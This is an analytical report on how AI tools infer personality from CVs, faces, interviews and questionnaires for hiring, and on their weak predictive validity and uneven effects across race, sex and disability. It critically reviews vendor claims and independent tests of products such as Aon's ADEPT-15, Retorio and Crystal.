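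In a chatbot study by Fan and colleagues (2023), software inferred personality traits from a conversation, and the scores helped predict students' academic performance even after the researchers controlled for admission test results and self-reported personality. However, the chatbot invited people to tell their life story, and such interviews can cover childhood, spiritual beliefs and political values. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, who describe Fan's study in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, consider these interviews unsuitable for hiring and instead built a chatbot that asks about behaviour at work.

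In one study, a chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions, and they typed their answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 model then scored each answer using a guide that described weak and strong answers. Its scores correlated with those of trained human raters at 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the adults, so the model could replace a human rater fairly well. But the human ratings had a near-zero correlation with the working adults' self-reported conscientiousness. Typed answers were also much shorter than spoken ones, at 48 words per question, compared with 166 in an earlier study where human interviewers asked the same questions.

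The machine scores added nothing to an ordinary personality questionnaire in predicting job performance, which participants rated themselves. They did improve predictions of helpful behaviour beyond the job description, such as showing new colleagues around. Among the working adults, the model's agreeableness and openness scores each explained a further 8% of the variation in this behaviour. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the researchers ran about 120 such tests across six outcomes, and around six would pass the usual threshold for significance even if the scores carried no information.

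Only Stevenor and colleagues compared scores with later supervisor ratings, for just 25 people. The correlations were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, which is higher than structured interviews achieve before corrections. The study was unlikely to detect a useful effect, so its results are not evidence for or against one. An employer would need performance ratings for about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05.

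### Faces and pay

The largest study of inferred personality and careers, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), used software that scores the Big Five traits from a face to analyse the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 graduates of American MBA programmes. Other researchers had built the software from volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers. According to The Week's *AI can make personality judgments based on our photographs* (2020), the volunteers uploaded selfies, and a start-up called BestFitMe worked on the project with two Moscow universities.

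The photo scores correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.14 to 0.36, which implies that the software would pick the higher scorer of two people 54% to 62% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues also found that graduates in the top fifth for "desirable" photo personality earned more in their first job than those in the bottom fifth, by 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. The gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7% after the researchers controlled for business school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph. The remaining gap for men was larger than the gap between Black and white men in the same data, while the one for women was smaller than the gap between Black and white women.

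The scores were also stable over time. Photos from student directories, taken about eight years earlier on average, produced much the same results as the LinkedIn photos. The scores were only weakly related to grades or admission test results, so they provided information that an employer would not already have. In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earned more when the traits inferred from their photos matched the demands of their occupation.

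The pay figures are estimates that the data company Revelio Labs calculated from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, without knowing what anyone earned. Two graduates with the same title and experience at the same bank would get about the same figure, even if one was excellent and the other close to being fired. The study therefore shows which jobs people got, but provides little evidence of how well they did them.

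Employers also see faces. If interviewers prefer people who look confident, a score that picks up confident looks will predict who gets the better-paid job, regardless of their personality. The researchers accounted for attractiveness, but a face can help or hurt somebody in many other ways. They acknowledge that other people's reactions to a face are one possible link between faces and character. An employer who selected on the photo score could then be repeating earlier employers' preferences and treating them as evidence about personality.

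The researchers ranked how "desirable" people's personalities were by the mix of traits they estimated went with higher pay among these graduates. The mix differed for other outcomes. Extraverted faces were associated with better pay but lower-ranked schools, and agreeable faces with higher-ranked schools for men and lower-ranked ones for women. An employer would have to work out the right mix for its own jobs, and the researchers say that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

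Critics objected to the whole enterprise, and a Gizmodo article likened it to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from skull shape. An article from McGill University about face-reading software in general points out that anyone who tests 18 personality factors on two small sets of photographs will find a couple that seem to work. That is a serious problem for small studies, but it doesn't explain a pattern across 96,909 people. The objection that employers may simply be responding to faces is harder to answer.

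Guenzel and colleagues do not advocate using photo scores to screen applicants. They note that software set to pass equal shares of each race and sex would still reject some people for a face they cannot change. Someone who worked hard to become more reliable would still get the same score.

### Multiplying the two links

Without good direct evidence, an employer can again estimate how well inferred scores predict job performance by multiplying two correlations. The first, between inferred scores and the questionnaire, was 0.25 for the CVs and also 0.25 for the best whole trait in the 555 interviews. The second, between the questionnaire and job performance, is 0.19 for conscientiousness.

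Suppose an applicant's inferred score is one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.25, the best guess for that applicant's questionnaire score is a quarter of a standard deviation above average. The best guess for performance is then 0.19 of that quarter:

0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475, or about 0.05

By the formula for ranking pairs, this gives a 51.5% chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better performer, or about 15 more correct choices per thousand pairs than a coin toss would give. An employer who hired the top-scoring fifth of applicants would get people at about the 53rd percentile of performance on average, compared with the 60th if the employer used the questionnaire itself.

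Better inference helps less than one might expect:

| What the machine works from | Correlation with the questionnaire | Expected correlation with performance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs or interview transcripts | 0.25 | 0.05 | 51.5% |
| A conversation designed to draw out traits | 0.42 | 0.08 | 52.5% |
| Facebook Likes (average of five traits) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 52.7% |
| A perfect copy of the questionnaire | 1.00 | 0.19 | 56.1% |

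The figure of 0.19 may be too high for applicants. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues combined many studies and found that personality tests predicted consistently better when little was at stake for the test-takers.

The multiplication assumes that the inferred score is related to performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire. That assumption is wrong for a model trained on observers' ratings. Earlier research cited by Sylvara and colleagues found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predict performance better than that person's own. If the raters' scores predicted performance as well as a full structured interview does (0.42), a model that correlates with them at 0.41 would reach about 0.17, close to the questionnaire. That is optimistic, since the raters in the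 video study were judging traits and not the quality of the answers.

The assumption also fails if the score picks up something else that helps people do the job. The full formula has a second term:

correlation with performance = 0.25 × 0.19 + p × √(1 − 0.25²) × √(1 − 0.19²)

If the inferred score is uncorrelated with performance among people with the same questionnaire score, its overall correlation with performance is 0.05. If the correlation among those people is 0.10, the overall correlation rises to 0.14, and about two thirds of that comes from something other than self-reported personality.

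Machine scores do seem to capture information that personality questionnaires miss. Grunenberg and colleagues compared their machine scores with the kinds of work applicants said interested them, such as finance or design. The questionnaire's correlations with these interests averaged 0.05, so if the machine scores were related to interests only through the questionnaire, their correlations should have averaged about 0.01. They averaged 0.14. The researchers suggest that the machine scores contain less noise and more work-relevant information. A simpler explanation is that a CV full of accounting courses reveals an interest in accounting. Hickman and colleagues' machine scores also improved predictions of students' maths test results beyond what self-reports and raters' scores could explain together.

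Verbal ability is the most likely other influence on the scores for the forty cover letters. A chat model may well rate the writer of a clear, well-organised letter as conscientious. If the job involves writing, that rating could predict performance better than 0.05, and the recruiter might conclude that the personality score works when it is actually measuring writing skill. For a warehouse job, the score would reject people for poor writing, and anyone who had a chat model draft the letter would pass. The employer would need evidence that writing matters in the job, which no study of conscientiousness can supply, and a short supervised writing exercise would measure the skill more directly.

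Machines can also score job simulations without inferring anyone's character. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes software that scored spoken responses to one such simulation. The scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of current employees at 0.17 to 0.25, and added 2.8% to the variation in performance that the employer's existing tests explained.

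## Who loses out when personality is scored?

*Group differences in personality* (Foldes, Duehr and Ones, 2008) combined more than 700 results from 44 personality questionnaires and found that most differences in average scores between five US racial groups were negligible. According to Sackett and colleagues, white people score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black people on cognitive ability tests, but only 0.16 higher on extraversion, 0.10 on openness, 0.09 on emotional stability and 0.03 on agreeableness. Black people score 0.07 higher on conscientiousness. An employer who wants to avoid adverse impact therefore has a good reason to prefer a personality questionnaire to a cognitive ability test.

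Some gaps are larger, especially on the narrower facets within each trait, where Foldes and colleagues found moderate differences between some groups. They warned of possible adverse impact against Black applicants on emotional stability, anxiety, extraversion and sociability; against Asian applicants on emotional stability, even temper, extraversion, dominance, sociability and conscientiousness; and against Hispanic applicants on sociability. White applicants could lose out on conscientiousness and its facets. An employer who builds a job profile from facets and weights sociability heavily is more likely to run into these gaps than one who uses conscientiousness alone.

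Men and women also score differently, and which group scores higher depends on the trait. Hilliard (2024), in *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools*, gave a 120-item questionnaire to 431 paid online participants and counted anyone above the median as passing. Women passed on emotional stability at 0.70 times the men's rate, men passed on agreeableness at 0.68 times the women's rate, and people aged 40 or over passed on openness at 0.75 times the younger group's rate. A profile that combines several traits can balance such differences. *Gender equity in hiring* tested 208 personality-based models, built for 18 employers, on 273,293 people and found average impact ratios of about 0.9 between the sexes. That average is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but some of the models could still have fallen below it.

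### How a cut-off enlarges a small gap

The gap in average scores doesn't tell an employer the gap in pass rates, which also depends on where the cut-off is. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is d standard deviations below group A's. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above A's average, it is c + d above B's, so

pass rate of B = 1 − Φ(c + d)

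where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If 20% of group A passes, c is 0.84. With a gap of 0.1, group B's cut-off is effectively 0.94, and 17.3% of B passes. The impact ratio is 17.3 ÷ 20, or 0.87, which meets the four-fifths rule. With a gap of 0.3, only 12.7% of B passes and the ratio is 0.63.

The ratio gets worse as the employer becomes more selective, because the bell curve thins out faster the further it is from the middle.

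| Gap between the group averages | 50% of A passes | 20% of A passes | 5% of A passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.16 (extraversion, Black and white people) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.79 (cognitive ability, Black and white people) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

If 1% of one group passes a personality questionnaire and another group scores 0.1 standard deviations lower on average, the second group's pass rate is 0.76 times the first's. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8, so the same questionnaire can meet the rule at a company that rejects half its applicants and fail it at one that rejects 99 in 100. Structured interviews have the same problem. The Black-white gap for them is 0.23 standard deviations, so when 20% of white applicants pass, the Black pass rate is 0.71 times the white rate.

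Employers have hoped to cancel out the gap on a reasoning test by adding a personality test. Ryan, Ployhart and Friedel (1998), in *Using personality testing to reduce adverse impact*, tried different weightings of the two on data from two large groups of applicants and found that the personality test did not compensate for the gap. If an employer gives equal weight to a reasoning test and a conscientiousness questionnaire whose scores are unrelated, the gap in the combined score is (0.79 − 0.07) ÷ √2, or about 0.51. At a 20% pass rate the ratio rises from 0.26 to 0.44, still far below 0.8. Dropping the reasoning test works better, and *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* concludes that doing so generally makes predictions of performance little or no less accurate.

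### When a score works for one group and not another

Groups can also pass at equal rates when the score measures one of them badly. In Hilliard's thesis, scores from the picture test, which infers traits from choices between images, correlated with the questionnaire at 0.60 to 0.78 overall. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.75 among white participants but −0.01 among Black participants. For agreeableness, it was 0.62 among white participants, 0.05 among Black participants and 0.08 among Asian participants. Extraversion scores worked about equally well for all these groups.

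If the conscientiousness result held in real use, an employer would be choosing among white applicants partly on conscientiousness and among Black applicants more or less at random. The most conscientious Black applicants would lose out, and an impact ratio would not show it. But these correlations are very uncertain, because the whole sample had only 73 Black participants. If the figures come from the quarter of the sample that Hilliard held back for testing, they are based on about 18 Black participants, and the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

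The picture test also had adverse impact. With a cut-off in the middle of the scores, men passed on agreeableness at 0.63 times the rate of women, and Asian participants passed on openness at 0.47 times the rate of the group with the highest pass rate. The questionnaire produced similar ratios, 0.68 and 0.51. The software had learned to reproduce the questionnaire's scores, including their differences between groups.

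Developers can train a model to avoid such gaps. In one of Hilliard's examples, a model that sorted people into high and low conscientiousness had an impact ratio of 0.37 between two ethnic groups. Changing the training method raised the ratio to 0.99 but lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 85%. Developers can also adjust finished scores according to a person's group, though Hilliard notes that this may be unlawful in the United States. Zhang et al. conclude that machine learning is unlikely to remove adverse impact from hiring but can bring small improvements.

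### What machine inference adds

Models that learn to match raters' scores of a video also learn the raters' prejudices. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes a mock-interview experiment in which software trained on human ratings often scored men well above women on professional and social skills. The experimenters suspected that gender stereotypes had influenced the human ratings. Raters can also disagree without prejudice, and *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) distinguishes bias from subjectivity, in which two interviewers weigh the same job-related strengths differently.

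*Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) followed such ratings through to a shortlist. Its model learned from a public collection of 15-second clips of people talking to a camera. Online workers had compared the clips in pairs, and their first impressions became Big Five scores and a score for how likely each person seemed to get an interview. The workers' interview scores were about 0.28 standard deviations lower for Black speakers than for white speakers. The model's gap was about 0.43, mainly because its scores were less spread out, so a similar difference in points equaled more standard deviations.

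The effect on a shortlist was much larger. The impact ratio for Black speakers was 0.47 among the 200 people who got the highest interview scores from the workers, and 0.11 among the model's top 200. Given the group sizes, the model's list had three Black people on it, compared with about 25 if pass rates had been equal. Men, who made up 41% of the speakers, got 42 of the 200 places. Mujtaba and Mahapatra tried several list lengths and chose 200 because it showed the gaps most clearly. The ratios moved towards 1 on longer lists, as the bell-curve arithmetic predicts.

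They then used image-generating software to make men look like women, Black speakers look like members of the majority group and people over 40 look younger, and had the model score the edited clips. In a version of the model that used only faces, the ratio rose from 0.29 to 3.31 for men and from 0.29 to 1.08 for Black speakers. Only the speakers' appearance had changed, so appearance was affecting the model's scores.

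The full model, which also used voice, words and background, gave more mixed results. The ratio for men still rose, from 0.44 to 1.80, but the ratio for Black speakers barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.44. The editing may have been too weak to test race properly, since a separate classifier still recognised 68% of the edited Black speakers as Black. The ratio for people over 40 fell from 1.12 to 0.36, but with only 226 of them, a few people joining or leaving the list can change the ratio a lot. A version trained only on transcripts had no gaps in average scores between groups, because it gave almost everybody the same score.

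The researchers tested their own model on clips that were not job interviews, so the ratios are weak evidence about any particular product. The result is still relevant to any vendor that trains software on first impressions.

Applicants may also lose out because of their accent or dialect. If speech-recognition software handles an applicant's accent badly and drops or garbles words, the applicant will seem to have said less, and a conscientiousness score that rises with the number of words may fall. An employer can check for this by comparing a sample of transcripts with the recordings for each accent. Even with a perfect transcript, dialect can still count against an applicant. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

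In their own experiment, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping work history, education and skills the same but changing cues to gender and ethnicity, such as names, pronouns and memberships. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, and all five gave the male versions a higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives and phrases the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With the same wording in both versions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt specified a senior expert.

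Differences by race were less consistent, and earlier studies that Keita and colleagues review differ on who benefits. In one, a GPT model that scored about 361,000 CVs favoured women and marked down Black men. In another, models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The five models in the 2026 experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, and newer models may behave differently.

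All of these experiments tested salaries, rankings or hiring scores, and none asked a model for a trait score. They give the recruiter with forty cover letters reason for caution, but they don't show how large the bias in a conscientiousness score would be. Taking the names off the letters is easy and worth doing, but it won't remove clues in the wording, which accounted for a good part of the salary gap.

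### Why pass rates miss disability

An employer can compare men's scores with women's because both groups are large and most applicants will state their sex on a form. This is harder for disability because the term covers conditions that have little in common, and personality scoring can affect people with each condition differently.

An autistic applicant may smile less or speak in a flat tone. Software that treats varied smiling as a sign of extraversion could score this applicant as unsociable, even if they work well with colleagues. Somebody with depression who answers a questionnaire honestly will probably agree with statements about stress and low mood, and get a poor score for emotional stability. A person with a stammer may say half as many words as other applicants in a two-minute answer. Stevenor and colleagues found that most trait scores rose with word count, so the stammer could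 lower nearly the whole profile.

Suppose a video screen passes half of the applicants without a disability. Among 100 disabled applicants, ten have speech impairments and only one of them passes, while the other 90 also pass at a rate of one half. That means 46 of the 100 pass, and the impact ratio is 0.92 (46% divided by 50%). The screen looks fair by this measure even though it rejected nine of the ten applicants with speech impairments.

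Separate pass rates for each condition would help show whether personality scoring disadvantages disabled applicants, but few employers have enough applicants with any one condition to calculate them. Many applicants also keep a disability private, and US employers generally may not ask about it before making an offer. Averages can hide errors when people with the same diagnosis differ. For example, if one autistic applicant gives very long answers and another very short ones, the software may overrate the first and underrate the second, and the errors cancel out.

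Removing pictures about mental health from a personality test may not stop the test from revealing it. Hilliard left pictures about anxiety and depression out of the picture test because making people choose between them could amount to asking whether they had a mental health condition. But the software still learned to predict the questionnaire's emotional stability score, and its predictions correlated with that score at 0.70. The score appears to have included the questions on anxiety and depression, because its maximum was 120, which requires all 24 questions. The remaining pictures may therefore have revealed some of what the missing ones would have.

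Hilliard's results for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, are more encouraging. This group generally had a worse experience of the tests than other people did, but the picture format showed some promise for narrowing the difference. The scoring models also generalized to neurodivergent test-takers without biased outcomes. This is useful evidence for a test without speech or video, although an average over many conditions can hide a large error for one of them.

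Chat models may also react to the mere mention of disability. In research that Keita and colleagues cite, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when disability-related awards were added to it, though a recruiter would expect an award to help.

### Are human interviewers any fairer?

An applicant who avoids the software usually faces a person instead, and people are also biased when they judge character. In more than 140 experiments across 30 countries, summarised by Keita and colleagues, researchers sent employers matched applications and found widespread racial discrimination that had changed little over time. In one of these experiments, with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

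The best direct comparison of human and AI scoring comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment led from Monash University in Australia. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Just over a thousand people completed a recorded interview. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same interviews with the same criteria. The tool used only transcripts and was trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. It scored skills such as communication, dependability and composure, some of which are close to personality traits, but did not produce a personality profile.

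The AI tool scored women about 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, about 0.21 higher. The difference was large at the top of the list:

| Top 10% of applicants, ranked by | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 62.9% | 30.0% |
| AI tool | 42.2% | 42.0% |
| Everyone interviewed | 59% | 32% |

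Avery and colleagues present this as evidence that AI may produce more diverse shortlists. The AI's shortlist was more diverse, but the recruiters' was closer to the mix of people interviewed. On these figures, the recruiters passed women at about 0.85 times the rate for men, which meets the four-fifths rule, while the AI tool passed men at about half the rate for women, which falls far short of it. Anyone who judges fairness by the four-fifths rule alone would have to prefer the recruiters.

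The better defence of the tool is that its scores were more accurate. The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. The tool's scores predicted this about equally well for men and women, and for minority and non-minority applicants. So the women on the AI tool's list may have been stronger candidates whom the recruiters underrated.

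The recruiters' scores also showed signs of careless judgment. Their marks for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their marks for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI tool, which suggests that first impressions influenced the later marks. Their scores drifted upwards over the day and became less informative. These errors can hurt candidates from any group.

Still, the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and finding a job is not the same as doing it well. Over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have been hired or rejected elsewhere using the software being tested. That would make its predictions look more accurate than they are. Wide use also makes mistakes more harmful, because a tool that underrates someone may keep them out of a job at every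 company that uses it, while a recruiter's mistake affects only one job. The experiment included only four recruiters, so it can't show how a typical recruiter would compare.

The recorded interview also put people off before anyone scored them. In a control group, 85% of applicants clicked a link to confirm their interest, which was all they had to do. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of the 94 people invited to a live one. Strong candidates dropped out too, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish, although they were about equally likely to continue in the control group. Telling applicants that AI would assess them made little difference, so the recorded format seems to be the main cause. In a separate survey, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected more competition in them.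 An employer who calculates pass rates only for completed interviews will miss everyone who gave up.

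## What do vendors sell, and what have outside tests found?

Employers that want personality scores usually buy them from a vendor, and then have to rely heavily on what the vendor chooses to publish about accuracy and fairness. The products differ mainly in what applicants must provide.

| What the software works from | Examples |
|---|---|
| Answers to a questionnaire | Aon's ADEPT-15, Hogan, Criteria |
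| Responses to pictures | Traitify |
| Typed or recorded interview answers | Sapia, HireVue, Retorio, Aon's vidAssess-AI |
| A CV or public profile | Humantic AI, Crystal |

A test can end up inside a much larger product when the company that owns it is bought. Paradox, a recruiting-software company, bought Traitify in 2021, and Workday, which sells personnel systems to large employers, bought Paradox in 2025.

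### What Aon claims for its questionnaire

Aon, a consulting and insurance group, gives more than 30 million assessments a year in 90 countries, according to its *Talent Assessment Products and Tools*. Its personality questionnaire, ADEPT-15, which was still on sale in mid-2026, scores 15 traits, ten of them based on the Big Five. Applicants choose between two statements matched for how flattering they sound, and the software uses their answers to pick the next pair. In *ADEPT 15*, Aon promises "culture-free" items with minimal differences by ethnicity, gender and disability status, but gives no figures for any group.

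Vendors give just as little support for their claims about performance. Aon claims in its fact sheet *ADEPT-15 Adaptive Employee Personality Test* (2022) that top-scoring people are "3x more likely to be top performers". The fact sheet cites no study and doesn't define "top" or identify the comparison group.

Because of those omissions, the slogan could describe either a mediocre test or an outstanding one. Suppose the test correlates with performance at 0.19, like an ordinary conscientiousness questionnaire, and scores and performance both follow bell curves. About 17% of the top tenth of scorers would then be in the top tenth of performers, compared with 5% of the bottom tenth of scorers, a ratio of more than three. If Aon instead compared the top fifth of scorers with everyone else, and counted the top fifth of performers, a ratio of three would require a correlation of about 0.49, higher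 than a structured interview achieves.

Aon also cites more than 8 million administrations of the test as proof. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer defending a test cannot rely on its reputation, its publisher's promotional material or how often people use it.

### The complaint against Aon

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, found better figures in Aon's 166-page technical manual, which had been available on a Norwegian support site. It used them in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising. The ACLU says Aon disabled the link to the manual after it filed discrimination charges over the same tests.

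Aon advised employers in a blog post not to buy tests with a reliability below 0.7. According to its own manual, when people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, ten of the 15 traits fell below 0.7, and the lowest, "Awareness", reached only 0.44. At that level, assuming scores follow a bell curve, about one person in three would move from above average to below it, or the other way, on a second attempt. A fit score that combines several traits should be more reliable than any one of them, and the ACLU's figures don't cover combined scores. But the separate trait scores contain a lot of noise, even though Aon's *Personality assessment with ADEPT-15*, a help page for Norwegian customers, advertises "high test reliability".

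The ACLU mainly alleges that Aon deceived buyers by calling its tests "bias-free" and promising "no adverse impact". It argues that ADEPT-15 asks about the same things as screening questionnaires for autism. An autistic applicant it represents remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face", and a common autism questionnaire contains almost the opposite statement. Other traits, such as "Positivity" and "Composure", overlap with symptoms of depression and anxiety. The only disability precaution the ACLU found in the manual was a review by outside lawyers, whose examples were words such as "seeing" and "hearing".

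This is a good reason to suspect that the test screens out autistic people, but the ACLU had no pass rates for autistic applicants, and the statements came from its client's memory. Aon has described a case in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. That comparison pools all disabilities, so it is weak evidence about autistic applicants.

The evidence on race is firmer, though it concerns gridChallenge, a memory game that measures ability, not personality. In Aon's own study, Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers, and Asian, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers scored 0.35 to 0.38 below. If an employer passed the top 20% of white applicants and the gap held among its applicants, the Black pass rate would be about 0.47 times the white rate. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket promise of no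 adverse impact, even if the gap is smaller than on many ability tests.

An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that clients use the tests alongside other screenings and reviews, and that the tests' design follows industry practice and EEOC guidelines. The spokesperson did not dispute any particular figure in that reply. The other screenings don't help applicants who are rejected at the first one, and Aon's marketing featured a company that screened out 62% of applicants with an Aon assessment.

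Law360 reported in 2024 that both the FTC and the EEOC were investigating. Neither appears to have announced a finding by 6 December 2026. The EEOC charge may have lost part of its legal basis, because the agency told its offices in September 2025 to close all investigations based on disparate impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Two years after the complaint, Aon's site still carried the claim about disability status that the ACLU had singled out.

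### Interviews: from faces to words

HireVue, one of the largest sellers of recorded interviews, used to score applicants' facial movements as well as their answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the FTC about this in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped scoring facial movements, saying its language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little. Its chief executive said the remaining benefit was not worth the public concern.

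Other vendors also gave up scoring faces and tone of voice and concentrate on word choice, according to SHRM, the American association for personnel managers. Aon's vidAssess-AI turns speech into text and scores the words against the ADEPT-15 traits. This removes one way that prejudice about appearance could affect the score, but the score now depends on the accuracy of the transcript. The ACLU points to a 2020 test in which IBM's speech recognition made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. One of vidAssess-AI's developers had written that the product used an IBM service, though perhaps not the version tested. On its Australian site, Aon nonetheless offered to "eliminate human bias" from interviews (*What if you could scan candidates’ words and automatically rate competency areas*).

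Retorio, a Munich start-up, kept visual analysis. Its software builds a Big Five profile from how a person behaves on video, and the company defends training it on observers' ratings instead of people's own answers. In *AI video interview*, Retorio promised a profile "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". Its model letter to applicants, *Template external applicant*, compares the software to a colleague who is not influenced by skin colour or dialect.

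In February 2021 the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of these claims. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes how reporters recorded an actress several times in different clothes and hairstyles. Glasses lowered her conscientiousness score, and a headscarf greatly lowered her neuroticism score. Changing the background, for example by adding a bookshelf, also changed the scores.

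Some of the change between outfits may have come from differences in the actress's delivery, but the effect of the background is harder to explain that way. Retorio did not deny the effects. It replied that such factors count in the assessment "just like in a normal job interview". That may well be true of software trained on observers' impressions, since people do judge others by their glasses. But it contradicts the model letter, which offers applicants an unbiased assessment on the grounds that the software is not like an ordinary interviewer.

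Anyone can see the same weakness in the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a demonstration tool whose Big Five scores shift with lighting, glasses and image filters. It is less clear how often this matters in real hiring. *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (2026) found that backgrounds revealing an applicant's personal or protected status were very rare and unrelated to the evaluations. That is reassuring about bookshelves and family photographs in general, but it doesn't show that a particular product's scores are unaffected by them. By 2025 Retorio was promoting uses that included sales, service and leadership coaching, and it is unclear whether it still sells the hiring tool.

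### Humantic AI and Crystal: the same person, a different score

Outsiders can test tools that read CVs and LinkedIn pages by feeding them documents, because the tools need nothing else from the applicant. Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal this way between November 2020 and September 2021 for *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), using ordinary subscriptions that cost about $3,000 in total. Humantic AI noticed after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined to stay independent.

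Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of "between 80-100%" and Crystal claimed 80%, based partly on users' own ratings and endorsements. Neither explained how it defined accuracy. Both tools scored people on DiSC, a four-trait model (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness) whose own website advised against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also gave Big Five scores.

The researchers collected CVs from 89 people and LinkedIn addresses from 92, mostly in their twenties. They then changed one thing at a time, scored everyone again and correlated the two sets of scores. They set the minimum acceptable correlation at 0.90, a textbook standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table shows the range of correlations across traits.

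| What changed | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| CV file format | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Same CV, scored 31 days later | 0.96 to 1.00 | identical scores |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | 0.08 to 0.69 | not tested |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | as low as 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

The 0.90 threshold is demanding, and many respectable questionnaires would miss it when people retake them weeks apart. But that doesn't excuse the result in the first row, where Crystal was given the same CV as a PDF and as plain text, so nothing about the applicant had changed.

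Scores agreed far less when the source switched from a CV to a LinkedIn profile. Crystal scored both on the same day, and its dominance scores correlated at 0.23. By the formula for ranking pairs, two applicants would keep the same order only about 57% of the time. Both vendors let employers rank some candidates from CVs and others from LinkedIn in one list, so an applicant's place could depend on which of the two the recruiter had. The comparison for Humantic AI is harder to interpret because four months passed between the two sets of scores. The last row is also ambiguous, since people edit their profiles and the vendors may have updated their software.

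An employer who checked only Crystal's median scores could easily miss its instability. Applicants' rankings changed from one test to the next, but the medians hardly moved, with conscientiousness always between 59 and 62.

The researchers traced part of the problem with Humantic AI to how it handled contact details. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software linked them permanently. From then on, it gave the same personality profile to any document with that email address, even one that was otherwise blank. One participant had listed contact details for referees, and the software linked a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn page. The link also worked in the other direction, so submitting a CV that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the score for the linked LinkedIn profile. The opt-out form appeared not to work, because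 the researchers could still generate profiles after using it.

These tests ended more than five years ago and both products may have changed, so the figures shouldn't be used to reject the current versions. The tests also measured only consistency. Rhea and colleagues did not compare the scores with questionnaires or job performance, and they left out the "match" scores that recruiters often see. But if a tool gives one person two unrelated scores, at least one of them is wrong. A buyer can repeat the file-format test in an afternoon.

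### What a bias audit establishes

Vendors often answer doubts about their tools by pointing to a bias audit, which compares pass rates or scores between groups, usually by sex and race. New York City requires one for many automated hiring tools. A good audit can show that a tool passed different groups at similar rates, in the data and at the cut-off examined. It doesn't show that the tool measures personality or predicts anything.

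If a vendor ignored applicants' answers and gave everyone a random number, men and women would pass at about the same rate, as would every racial group. The impact ratios would be close to 1, so with enough applicants the product would pass its audit every year, even though it would be useless to the employer.

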